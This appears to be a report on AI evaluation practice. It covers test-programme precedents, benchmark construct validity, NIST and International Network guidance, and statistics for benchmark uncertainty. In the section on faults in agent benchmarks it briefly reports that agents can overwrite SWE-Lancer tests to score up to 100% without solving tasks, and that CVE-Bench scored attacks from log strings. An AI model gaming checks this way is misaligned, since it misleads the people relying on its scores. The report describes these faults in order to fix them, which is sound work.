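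International work on the question overlapped with the tests. Work on the standard began on 3 August 2020, according to DIN's *Information technology*, a project record from the German standards body. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2021) then described NIST's test alongside other studies. The standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), came out in October 2024, almost five years after NIST's report. It includes both the comparison with the geometric mean and an alternative, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The editors came from a separate laboratory, the Maryland Test Facility, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, so NIST shares the credit. By 20 January 2025, ISO/IEC had already marked the standard for revision.

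### Rescue robots

The robot programme is the closest of the four to what the TEST AI Act proposes. It began in 2005, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid NIST to develop tests for robots that search collapsed buildings. According to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Standards Development Process* (2017), the team started by asking urban search-and-rescue crews what they needed a robot to do and picking a committee at ASTM International, a US-based standards body, to publish the results.

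A proposed test then went through two kinds of trial before it reached the ASTM committee. NIST first used robot competitions to refine the physical apparatus, such as an obstacle for a robot to climb. It then took the apparatus to training facilities for emergency responders, to check that the test was useful to the people who would buy and operate the robots. One of the competitions, RoboCupRescue, started in 2001 as a contest for research teams. According to ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), it gradually became "a rigorous validation exercise" for the test methods.

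The suite grew slowly, to 15 standard methods by July 2016, eleven years after the start. ASTM was then working to double that number (*ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2016). The suite now includes more than 50 methods for ground, aerial and maritime robots, and according to NIST, dozens of places around the world have built copies of the apparatus. ASTM puts the year in the name of each version, so a fire department can see whether two robots took the same version of a test. For example, E2804-20, listed in Jacoff's *Ground Tests*, is the 2020 version of one method.

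### VAMAS

VAMAS, the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards, grew out of the 1982 G7 summit at Versailles. It organises studies in which laboratories in different countries measure the same material, and it passes the findings to standards bodies rather than issuing standards itself.

One of its studies dealt with residual stress, the stress that stays locked inside a metal part after manufacture. Laboratories can use neutron beams to measure it deep inside a part without cutting the part open, but in the mid-1990s they had no agreed procedure. From 1996, neutron laboratories measured the same kind of test piece, an aluminium plug fitted tightly into a ring, and compared their results. ISO published the method in 2001 as a "Technology Trends Assessment", which has much less standing than a standard but gave laboratories a common text to work from after about five years. The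 method became a technical specification in 2005 and a full international standard, ISO 21432, in 2019, 23 years after the measurements began.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What changed along the way | What came out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Tasks and document collections | Methods that researchers adopted directly | Yearly rounds since 1992 |
| Fingerprint templates | The definition of a minutia | A draft revision of an existing standard | Standard in 2004, draft revision in 2006 |
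| Face recognition across groups | The summary measures | ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Almost five years from NIST's report |
| Rescue robots | The test apparatus | A suite of ASTM standards | 15 methods within eleven years |
| Residual stress (VAMAS) | The status of the document | ISO 21432 | Five years to a provisional text, 23 to a standard |

In each case the task stayed much the same while the systems or laboratories changed. A robot has to climb the same stairs whatever its internal design, and whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the system comparing them. This let the organisers repeat the test, find faults in it and fix them without starting again.

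The hosts were also neutral in that they did not sell the products under test, which matters most when results are embarrassing. Rowe and colleagues credit TREC with creating a setting where researchers from companies and universities discussed specific failures, which they say is uncommon even among academics.

Most of the programmes also had a customer. DHS needed to know which robots to recommend, and the federal government needed identity cards that would work with equipment from several suppliers. The TEST AI Act does not guarantee that its testbeds will have a customer.

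### Where general-purpose AI differs

The TREC-8 test collection stayed useful because search systems choose from a fixed set of documents. Once an assessor has judged a document, the judgement can be used to score any system that retrieves it, including one built 20 years later. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, so old judgements of other chatbots' answers are of little use. Someone has to mark the new answers, which is slow when they are long and may be partly right, and people will disagree about the marks.

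TREC itself has run into this problem. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a task in which participants predict which language models will answer a question best. The organisers had planned to pool the answers of the top-ranked models and have NIST assessors label them. Instead, NIST wrote reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the models' answers against these on a three-point scale. It is unclear how closely its grades match those the assessors would have given. In another track that year, five groups submitted automated judgements of whether documents were relevant, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best agreed with human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. GPT-5 may have done better than that, because comparing an answer with a reference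 is probably easier than judging relevance without one.

A test programme can cope with rapid change in the technology it tests, as NIST did with face recognition by accepting new algorithms continuously and running them on the same task. The bigger problem comes when the real task outgrows the test. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had revitalised research on search but had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections did not keep pace in size with those the companies were using. A test of short chatbot conversations could lose relevance in a similar way if agencies start using the same models to process whole claims.

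Companies in the fingerprint test give NIST a software library, which NIST runs on its own machines and can run again, using the same file, a year later. When a company hosts the model being tested, the tester depends on the company to keep the old version available and may not find out when something changes.

### The case against standardising now

Some people argue that AI evaluation is too immature to standardise, and that doing so now would lock in poor methods. Once a method is an official standard, buyers write it into contracts, developers tune their products to it, and test laboratories invest in equipment and training. Correcting a mistake then imposes costs on all of them, so they have reasons to tolerate it. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, the New York University economist Lane (2026) adds that governments can use technical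 standards to keep foreign products out. A poor standard that protected a market in this way would be especially hard to remove.

The fingerprint case partly supports this argument. The committee published a definition that was too loose, before anyone had tested it across companies. The federal identity card programme still relies on INCITS 378 templates two decades later, which shows how long a format can last once people depend on it.

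The usual reply is that a standards body can publish early if it labels the method provisional, numbers each version and expects to revise it. The fingerprint case arguably also supports this. NIST could compare standard templates from 14 companies only because they had all implemented the same format, and a draft revision followed within about two years. If the committee had waited for a mature method, it would have had to find the ambiguity some other way. VAMAS is a clearer example, because readers could judge from the status of each ISO document how far to trust the method.

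Versioning makes scores harder to compare over time. Rowe and colleagues describe how one TREC team dealt with this by running each year's improved search system on the original 1992 collection, which let them separate progress in the systems from changes in the test. A testbed could make the same distinction by keeping a few old open-weight AI models and running them on every new version of a method. The new standard on differences between groups offers more than one way to summarise the same error rates, so a company could report whichever makes its product look best. A provisional method can leave questions open, but it should name one default measure.

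On balance, the cases favour publishing a method early and making it compulsory late. The main trouble with INCITS 378 was that people came to depend on it before its faults were fixed. For AI, a standards body could standardise some things now, such as which settings a tester must report and how to number versions of a benchmark, because these will be useful whichever tasks turn out to be the right ones. The tasks and marking rules should stay provisional until several laboratories have compared results. NIST's Zero Drafts project on testing is already cautious in this way, since it leaves out specific methods. Buyers may still ignore the word "provisional", and a standards body can do little about that beyond putting an expiry date on the document.

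### Finding out whether a standard had any effect

Four cases can't establish how often test programmes succeed. These four are easy to study because they lasted long enough to produce reports, standards and, for TREC, an economic assessment. A programme that closed after two years with nothing to publish leaves few records, so features of the successful ones, such as a neutral host, may have been just as common among the failures. By 2021, NIST had run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of AI systems, and its draft plan from that year lists many of them. Following up every entry would give a fairer picture, as would checking what became of plans such as the conference on trustworthy AI, modelled on TREC, that the draft announced.

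There is also no comparison group for isolating TREC's effect. Search systems improved a great deal after 1992, but in the same period computers became faster and the web created an enormous demand for search.

In a report that NIST published in January 2026, and which does not necessarily reflect NIST's views, Lane proposes a way to evaluate the effects of AI standards. The approach comes from the evaluation of social programmes, and Lane notes that nobody has yet applied it to AI standards or to standards in general. An evaluator starts with a theory of change, a written account of how the standard is supposed to have its effect. It runs from inputs (such as experts' time) through activities (drafting and consensus), outputs (the published document) and outcomes (mainly adoption) to goals such as more trustworthy systems. The evaluator then estimates the counterfactual, which is what would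 have happened without the standard or with a different one.

Lane's running example is data integration, which means combining records from different sources. A single medical examination can leave records with a clinic, a laboratory and an insurer, each of which may identify the patient differently. Software has to match the records that belong to the same person. Two files of a million records each have a trillion possible pairs, so people increasingly use AI for this. Many of them have no training in choosing between error measures. They may not realise, for instance, that reducing the number of missed matches can increase the number of wrong ones. A standard could include guidance on choosing a measure and reporting the reason for the choice.

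Suppose that organisations adopting such a standard cut their matching errors from 10% to 6% in a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the standard with four percentage points. But if similar organisations without the standard went from 10% to 8% over the same year, perhaps because the software improved, the standard's own effect is closer to two points:

(10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2

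A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in adopters' error rates with the change in non-adopters' error rates over the same period. It accounts for adopters having had lower error rates from the start, which matters because AI standards are mostly voluntary and careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt them. The estimate will be wrong if adopters were already improving faster than the others. It also requires error rates from before the standard came out, so data collection has to start while the committee is still drafting.

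The approach is sound, but using it on AI standards will be difficult. Products often draw on several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. The final goals may also take a long time to achieve. Lane cites research on agriculture in which returns most commonly took 11 to 20 years, and suggests that evaluators will often have to look at early outcomes such as adoption, which downloads, citations and surveys can partly indicate. Adoption is a weak substitute for effect, though, because people can adopt a flawed standard as widely as a good one. At one point the report also assumes what it sets out to test, stating that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation".

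A standards body could create its own comparison group. For example, it could recruit 40 agencies that want a new testing standard, give it to 20 chosen at random, with training, immediately, and give it to the rest a year later. Random choice would remove the problem of careful organisations adopting first. Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies using existing data can be quite cheap. She also acknowledges that some standards can't be fully evaluated because there will be too few cases or too many other things changing at once.

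## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

A benchmark score counts the tasks that a system got right. It takes an argument to turn that count into a claim about an ability, such as "this model is good at scientific reasoning", and construct validity depends on how strong that argument is. Psychologists developed this kind of argument in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. AI evaluation also needs one, whereas the test programmes in biometrics largely avoided the problem because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact.

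### A validity argument for GPQA-Diamond

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 85% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and concludes that the model is good at scientific reasoning. The developer first has to define the construct. "Reasoning" could mean only drawing a conclusion from facts given in the question, or it could also include recalling the right facts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends that when people can't agree on what a concept includes, benchmark authors should at least state what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The developer might therefore define reasoning as "combining known principles to reach a conclusion that the model has not seen stated".

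That definition makes the questions harder to justify, because a chemistry question that looks difficult may need only one obscure fact. The developer could ask scientists to rate how much each of the 198 questions depends on knowledge, reading and reasoning, and then report a separate score for the questions that depend mainly on reasoning.

The source of a benchmark's questions also affects what it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Multiple-choice science questions have a similar limitation because each needs one clearly correct answer. This leaves out much of scientific reasoning, such as designing an experiment or deciding that the data are too weak to support a conclusion.

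Scoring looks simple, since a script compares the model's letter with the answer key. But each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25%. If a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score *p* is

p = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (p − 0.25)/0.75

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 85% corresponds to working out 80% of the answers, and a score of 40% to working out 20%. The model with about twice the score therefore works out four times as many answers. This calculation is too simple for real models, which can often rule out an option or two without reaching the answer. The developer should also read a sample of the model's working, because a correct letter can follow from bad reasoning. They should also check that the scoring script recognises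 answers in an unexpected form.

### Comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks

If GPQA-Diamond measures reasoning, it should rank models in much the same order as other reasoning tests do (convergent validity). Its ranking should be less similar to those from tests of other things, such as factual knowledge (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias", based on its authors' description or an existing classification. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then calculated how closely each remaining pair agreed in ranking the models.

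Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. The team checked this against individual answers by fitting two statistical models to each pair of benchmarks. One gave each AI model a single ability across the pair, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. The team then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since the improvement was 0.062 when the team paired tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether it refuses harmless ones.

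This means that agreement with other reasoning benchmarks would be weak evidence that GPQA-Diamond measures reasoning in particular. It does not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same. Newer or larger AI models may be better at both recall and reasoning, just as height and vocabulary rise together in children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for a general ability of this kind.

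Test format also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the team grouped the benchmarks only by whether they use a language model as judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what they claim to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore make its model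 appear fairer just by improving the model's reasoning.

The developer in the example can therefore claim only that, under the stated settings, the model correctly answers 85% of a particular set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, which is still worth knowing. A claim that the model would be useful in a laboratory would need evidence from real use. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, generally valid as a test of school maths, but they are more cautious about using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

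### Metrology, social science and general capability

Some researchers think AI evaluation needs a formal theory of measurement. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes building one from metrology, psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) and mathematics. One component is the representational theory of measurement, in which measuring means assigning numbers so that the relations between them match the relations between the things measured. If model A is at least as capable as model B, A's number must be at least as large as B's. Numbers can be assigned this way only if the relation is consistent. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

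That condition can easily fail. Suppose "more capable" means better in most subjects, and three models rank like this:

| Subject | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | A | B | C |
| Chemistry | B | C | A |
| Biology | C | A | B |

A beats B in physics and biology, B beats C in physics and chemistry, and C beats A in chemistry and biology. One overall score each for A, B and C cannot represent this cycle. Averaging the subject scores would still produce a ranking, but it could change with the weight testers gave each subject.

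The best argument for a formal theory is that engineers' tools for analysing risk only work on quantities with known properties. Raising accuracy from 40% to 50% and raising it from 80% to 90% are both gains of ten points, but the first cuts errors by a sixth and the second by half. Anyone who averages such gains treats them as equal, perhaps without noticing.

The theory does not exist yet, and Perrier lists several serious obstacles to developing it: the attributes people want to measure overlap and lack clear definitions, the systems change over time, and their performance depends heavily on context. Length was easier to measure because two rods laid end to end have a combined length, and nobody knows of an equivalent operation for reasoning. A standards body can't wait for the full theory, but it could already require each standard to state whether its scores can only be used to rank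 systems or whether the differences between scores can also be compared.

Other researchers treat AI measurement as a problem for social science, where people have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. They think the most important step is deciding what a concept means before measuring it. The strongest evidence for this view comes from safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Better statistics would not fix this if the benchmark designers meant different things by the label. Similarly, staff at a benefits office might call a chatbot biased if it gave shorter answers to claimants who write in poor English, or only if it gave them wrong answers.

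One objection is that people may never agree on what counts as bias or harm, yet a standard needs a definition. A second, technical objection, which Desai and colleagues raise about their own method, is that measures of one concept do not always have to agree. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for instance, combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. A standards body can deal with much of both problems by naming the quantity to be measured instead of the concept. For example, laboratories can measure "difference in accuracy between groups of claimants", and people who mean something else by bias can write a different standard.

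A more basic doubt is whether general capability is a single quantity. Some of the best evidence is in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from researchers at Princeton University who evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and a model's ability to predict its own failures, barely improved. An agent that always fails the same tasks is much easier to work around than one that fails different tasks on each run, even if both succeed 70% of the time.

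People who favour a single measure can reply that Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, so one number predicts a lot. Summarisation was the only capability they tested that clearly did not fit this pattern. Both sides are probably right about different uses. A general index could help an agency draw up a shortlist of models, but it would not show whether a chatbot gives the same claimant the same advice twice. A standard for a specific use should report such properties separately.

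### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers make a validity argument. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. Screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

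One expert coded each paper, answering 21 questions about the concept, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims. The main results were as follows:

| What the papers contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of the concept | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Tasks chosen only because the data were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Any evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
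| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query in response to a user's question.

These figures describe what authors wrote, which is only indirect evidence of whether their benchmarks work, because a test can be valid even if no one has written an argument for it, and the arguments that are written can be poor. The coding also took a fair amount of judgement. For 46 papers that experts reviewed twice, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very influential.

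Even so, the broad pattern is probably right, because coding errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. Almost half the papers offered no evidence of construct validity. A standards body that wants to adopt a published benchmark should therefore expect to gather much of the validity evidence itself.

### Faults in tests of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, so a test of its abilities can go wrong in more places. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides these faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A test has task validity if agents with the ability being tested can complete the task and agents without it cannot. It has outcome validity if the automatic check passes when the agent has completed the task and fails otherwise.

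The team collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They wrote a checklist based on these benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to measure how much the faults changed the scores. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting of results.

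| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks designed to be impossible | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | The checks vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
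| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

On the τ-bench airline tasks, the agent that did nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The figures in the table are different kinds of evidence. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and is weak evidence of how inflated ordinary scores were. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying because they come from work by real systems. The team chose popular benchmarks that covered a range of abilities instead of a random sample, so seven in ten can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks, though it is still a bad result for the ones developers rely on most.

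*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a test of how well agents improve on published machine-learning methods, includes a self-assessment against the checklist. The main gap in that assessment is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

### NIST's draft guidance

Official guidance now covers much of the validity argument. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide from January 2026 to benchmark tests that software can run and score. Its practices are voluntary, and it organises them into three stages:

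1. Define the objectives of the evaluation and select benchmarks.
2. Implement and run the evaluation.
3. Analyse and report the results.

The first stage covers the construct, meaning what the benchmark is intended to measure, and the choice of tasks. The second includes looking for faults in the test, and the third asks evaluators to qualify their claims. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version.

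In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Princeton researchers support the draft's structure but want more attention to reliability. They say the draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated attempts should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a system is consistent. They also found that faulty answer keys particularly distort measures of how well an agent predicts its own failures, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

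Guidance of this kind covers what evaluators should consider, but not yet how to decide whether a benchmark is valid. NIST still lists it as an open question how evaluators can assess the validity of existing benchmarks from public information.

### The International Network's best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) links that list to NIST's own draft. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first full guidance document, published in July.

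*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its instructions include deciding why they are testing, defining the construct, and explaining why the benchmark measures it. Several instructions repeat the checklist in Bean and colleagues' review almost word for word, so the review influenced official guidance within about eight months.

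Evaluators should also inspect questions by hand where possible, and record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some outcome. If they use software to mark answers, they should compare a representative sample of its marks with human judgements. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score automatically, which is a good reason to choose the construct before the scoring method.

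To avoid fitting the instructions too closely to the test, the Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions to tune the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This would be difficult with a small benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond, where only about 40 to 60 questions would be left for the final score, too few to separate models of similar ability.

The document does not cover how to build new evaluations or how to interpret results. It also leaves out:

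- tests of AI agents
- adversarial tests of a model's safeguards
- assessments that require specialist expertise
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people do a task
- open-world evaluations, an emerging approach

The lack of guidance on interpretation matters most for validity, because an evaluator could follow every step and still present a GPQA-Diamond score as proof of scientific reasoning. The third stage of NIST's draft partly fills this gap. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is meant to help an agency build its own benchmark when it has an unusual task and no suitable public one. For agents, the Network refers readers to Zhu and colleagues, among others, and AISI expects its next guidance to give particular attention to agents.

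### Testing a validity claim in a testbed

A validity argument or an audit can show why a conclusion might be wrong. In a testbed, researchers can also change the tasks and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, and found two flaws that inflated scores. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it, which raised scores by 32.5%. In another task, agents could reach a target server directly without attacking the application, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

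A testbed could put the claim about GPQA-Diamond to a similar test. The classic design, published by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske in 1959, measures several traits by several methods. Desai and colleagues could not apply it fully because existing benchmarks don't vary concept and format systematically. A testbed could commission the four sets of questions needed, covering reasoning and knowledge, each in multiple-choice and free-response versions. If the multiple-choice reasoning score reflects reasoning, it should agree more closely with the free-response reasoning score than with the multiple-choice knowledge score. The opposite result would suggest that format affects the score more than reasoning does.

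For a benefits chatbot, the changes can be simpler. The testers could take a question about a claimant who qualifies and raise the claimant's earnings above the limit, which changes the correct advice. They could also change only the claimant's name, which should leave the advice the same. If the chatbot gets 90% of the original questions right but only 60% of those with new earnings, the office should stop claiming that the chatbot can work out entitlement.

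Writing matched questions and paying experts to check them will probably cost more than the computing. Desai and colleagues used only about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, a type of AI processor, for their whole study. The experts should also answer both versions of each question, because a rewritten question may simply be harder. If their scores fall as much as the chatbot's, the drop is weak evidence about the chatbot.

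A conclusion that holds under ten changes could still fail under an eleventh, so the standard should list the changes the testers tried and the results. Testers also cannot use a testbed to choose between definitions. If one agency wants a chatbot to encourage borderline claimants to apply and another wants it to send them to an adviser, the testers can score the same answers both ways and show whether the ranking of chatbots changes, but the agencies still have to decide which behaviour they want.

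## How uncertain a benchmark score is

A valid test can still give an imprecise score. If a benefits office puts the same 200 questions to a chatbot twice, the score will usually change a little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If the office writes 200 new questions of the same kind, the score will probably change more. The office may want to know how well the chatbot answers the original 200 questions, or how well it answers questions of that kind in general. NIST's report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, treats these as two different measurements, and the change caused by new questions matters only for the second.

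### Two accuracies behind one average

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the items in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its expected score on all the items that could have been in it. Evaluators usually estimate both with the same number, the average over all the answers, but the margin of error is much larger for generalised accuracy.

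Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the specific test items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, so learners only have to know those questions. The benefits office needs generalised accuracy because claimants will not ask its 200 test questions word for word.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, treated benchmark questions as a sample before NIST's report did. It describes them as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population and works out most of the statistics below.

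### The two standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has *n* items and the testers run *K* trials of each. On any one item, the system has some probability *p* of answering correctly. Two quantities describe how its answers vary:

- *W*, the within-item variance, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items. It is zero if the system always gives the same result on the same item.
- *B*, the between-item variance, is the variance of *p* from one item to another. It is zero if every item is equally hard for the system.

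If the trials are independent, averaging over *nK* answers shrinks the within-item variance by a factor of *nK*. This is the only source of chance error in benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed:

(standard error of benchmark accuracy)² = W/(nK)

For generalised accuracy, the testers might also have drawn an easier or harder set of items, which adds a term:

(standard error of generalised accuracy)² = B/n + W/(nK)

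The new term does not depend on *K*, because running a hard question 50 times gives a precise score on that question but no information about other questions.

Suppose the chatbot averages 70% on 200 questions with five trials each, with *B* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.06. The standard error of its benchmark accuracy is √(0.06/1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. For generalised accuracy it is √(0.15/200 + 0.06/1,000), or about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margins, so the office can report 70% ± 1.5 points for these questions and 70% ± 5.6 points for questions like them.

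Testers can estimate *B* and *W* separately if they run at least two trials of each item. They estimate *W* from how often repeated answers to the same item disagree. They then estimate *B* by subtracting *W*/*K* from the variance of the item averages, because chance differences between trials add that amount to the variance. With one trial per item, they can only estimate *B* + *W*, which for right-or-wrong answers equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average score, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the example. The simple margin-of-error formula for sizing a pilot, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is therefore the formula for generalised accuracy with one trial per item.

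A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent. This gives a standard error of √(0.21/1,000), or about 1.4 points, which is nearly twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and half the correct figure for generalised accuracy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found nearly the same errors on real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. For a typical model, treating all the answers as independent made the interval 1.96 times too wide for those 99 problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones. In their simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

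One of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had results close to those in the worked example, with an average of 69.1%, *B* of 0.151 and *W* of 0.065. The 95% interval for its average was 4.5 points wide for those 99 problems and 16.2 points wide for similar problems.

### Comparing two systems item by item

Suppose a rival chatbot scores 73% on the same 200 questions, also with five trials each and the same *B* and *W*. (A score of 73% implies slightly smaller variances, but the effect here is negligible.) If the office treats the two results as independent, it adds their squared standard errors to get the squared standard error of the difference. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points and the margin is 2.1, so the rival is clearly better on these questions. For generalised accuracy, the standard error is 4.0 points and the margin is 7.9, so a different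 choice of questions could easily produce a three-point lead.

The results are not really independent, however, because both chatbots answered the same questions. If the office happened to pick hard questions, both scores fell, and much of that bad luck cancels when it subtracts one score from the other. The office can take advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If *r* is the correlation between the two chatbots' chances of success across questions, the formula becomes

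(standard error of the difference)² = 2B(1 − r)/n + 2W/(nK)

| Correlation between the chatbots | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

If the correlation is 0.9, comparing item by item cuts the margin by more than half, but a three-point lead is still slightly smaller than the margin. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, and the results suggest that a correlation between 0.7 and 0.9 would be realistic for the example. Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, and the results on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, correspond to 0.9 or more.

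This also changes how much repeated trials help. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, whereas Wang recommends averaging over many answers to detect much smaller differences. These findings are compatible because *B* is usually the larger term in a single score, and repetition doesn't reduce it. In a paired comparison, most of *B* cancels, which leaves *W* as the main source of error. With a correlation of 0.9, going from five trials to eight would be enough to show that the rival chatbot is better on similar questions. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

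None of this is possible if each developer publishes only an average. The office would need the score on every item from both systems.

### How many items and how many trials

The formulas let a team work out the size of a test before paying for it. With the same *B* and *W* as before, the options look like this:

| Items | Trials of each | Answers to mark | Standard error, these items | Standard error, similar items |
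|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

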